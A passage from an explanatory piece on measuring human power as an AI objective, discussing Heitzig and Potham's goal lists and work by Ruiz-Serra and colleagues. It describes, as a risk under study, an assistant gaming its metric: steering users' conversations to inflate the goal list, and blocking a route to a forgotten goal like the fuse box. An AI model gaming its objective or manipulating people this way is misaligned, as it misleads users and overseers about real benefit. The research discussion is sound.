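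As one fix, Heitzig and Potham discuss making every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. But then the problem with the switches returns. In three steps, a person with seven switches can reach 64 settings, counting the starting one. Ignoring discounting, that gives them 6 bits of power. Someone who can enter any of the four rooms can reach only five states, including the hall, which gives them 2.3 bits.

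An assistant might also influence the list of goals. Adding a goal that people can attain always raises their measured power, and leaving out one they can't attain doesn't lower it. Heitzig and Potham hope to draw the list from what language models have learned about human goals, but they warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate lists. If the assistant's own conversations feed into that training, it could encourage people to talk about the many things they could do in the kitchen, which would raise their measured power without making any more of their goals attainable.

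A designer could prevent this by fixing the list of goals before use. But then the assistant couldn't use evidence to add a goal the designer had forgotten, such as reaching the fuse box, and it would lose nothing by blocking the way there. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a robot maximising this kind of power can game the choice of goals. They have announced a companion paper on the problem and an architectural change meant to fix it.
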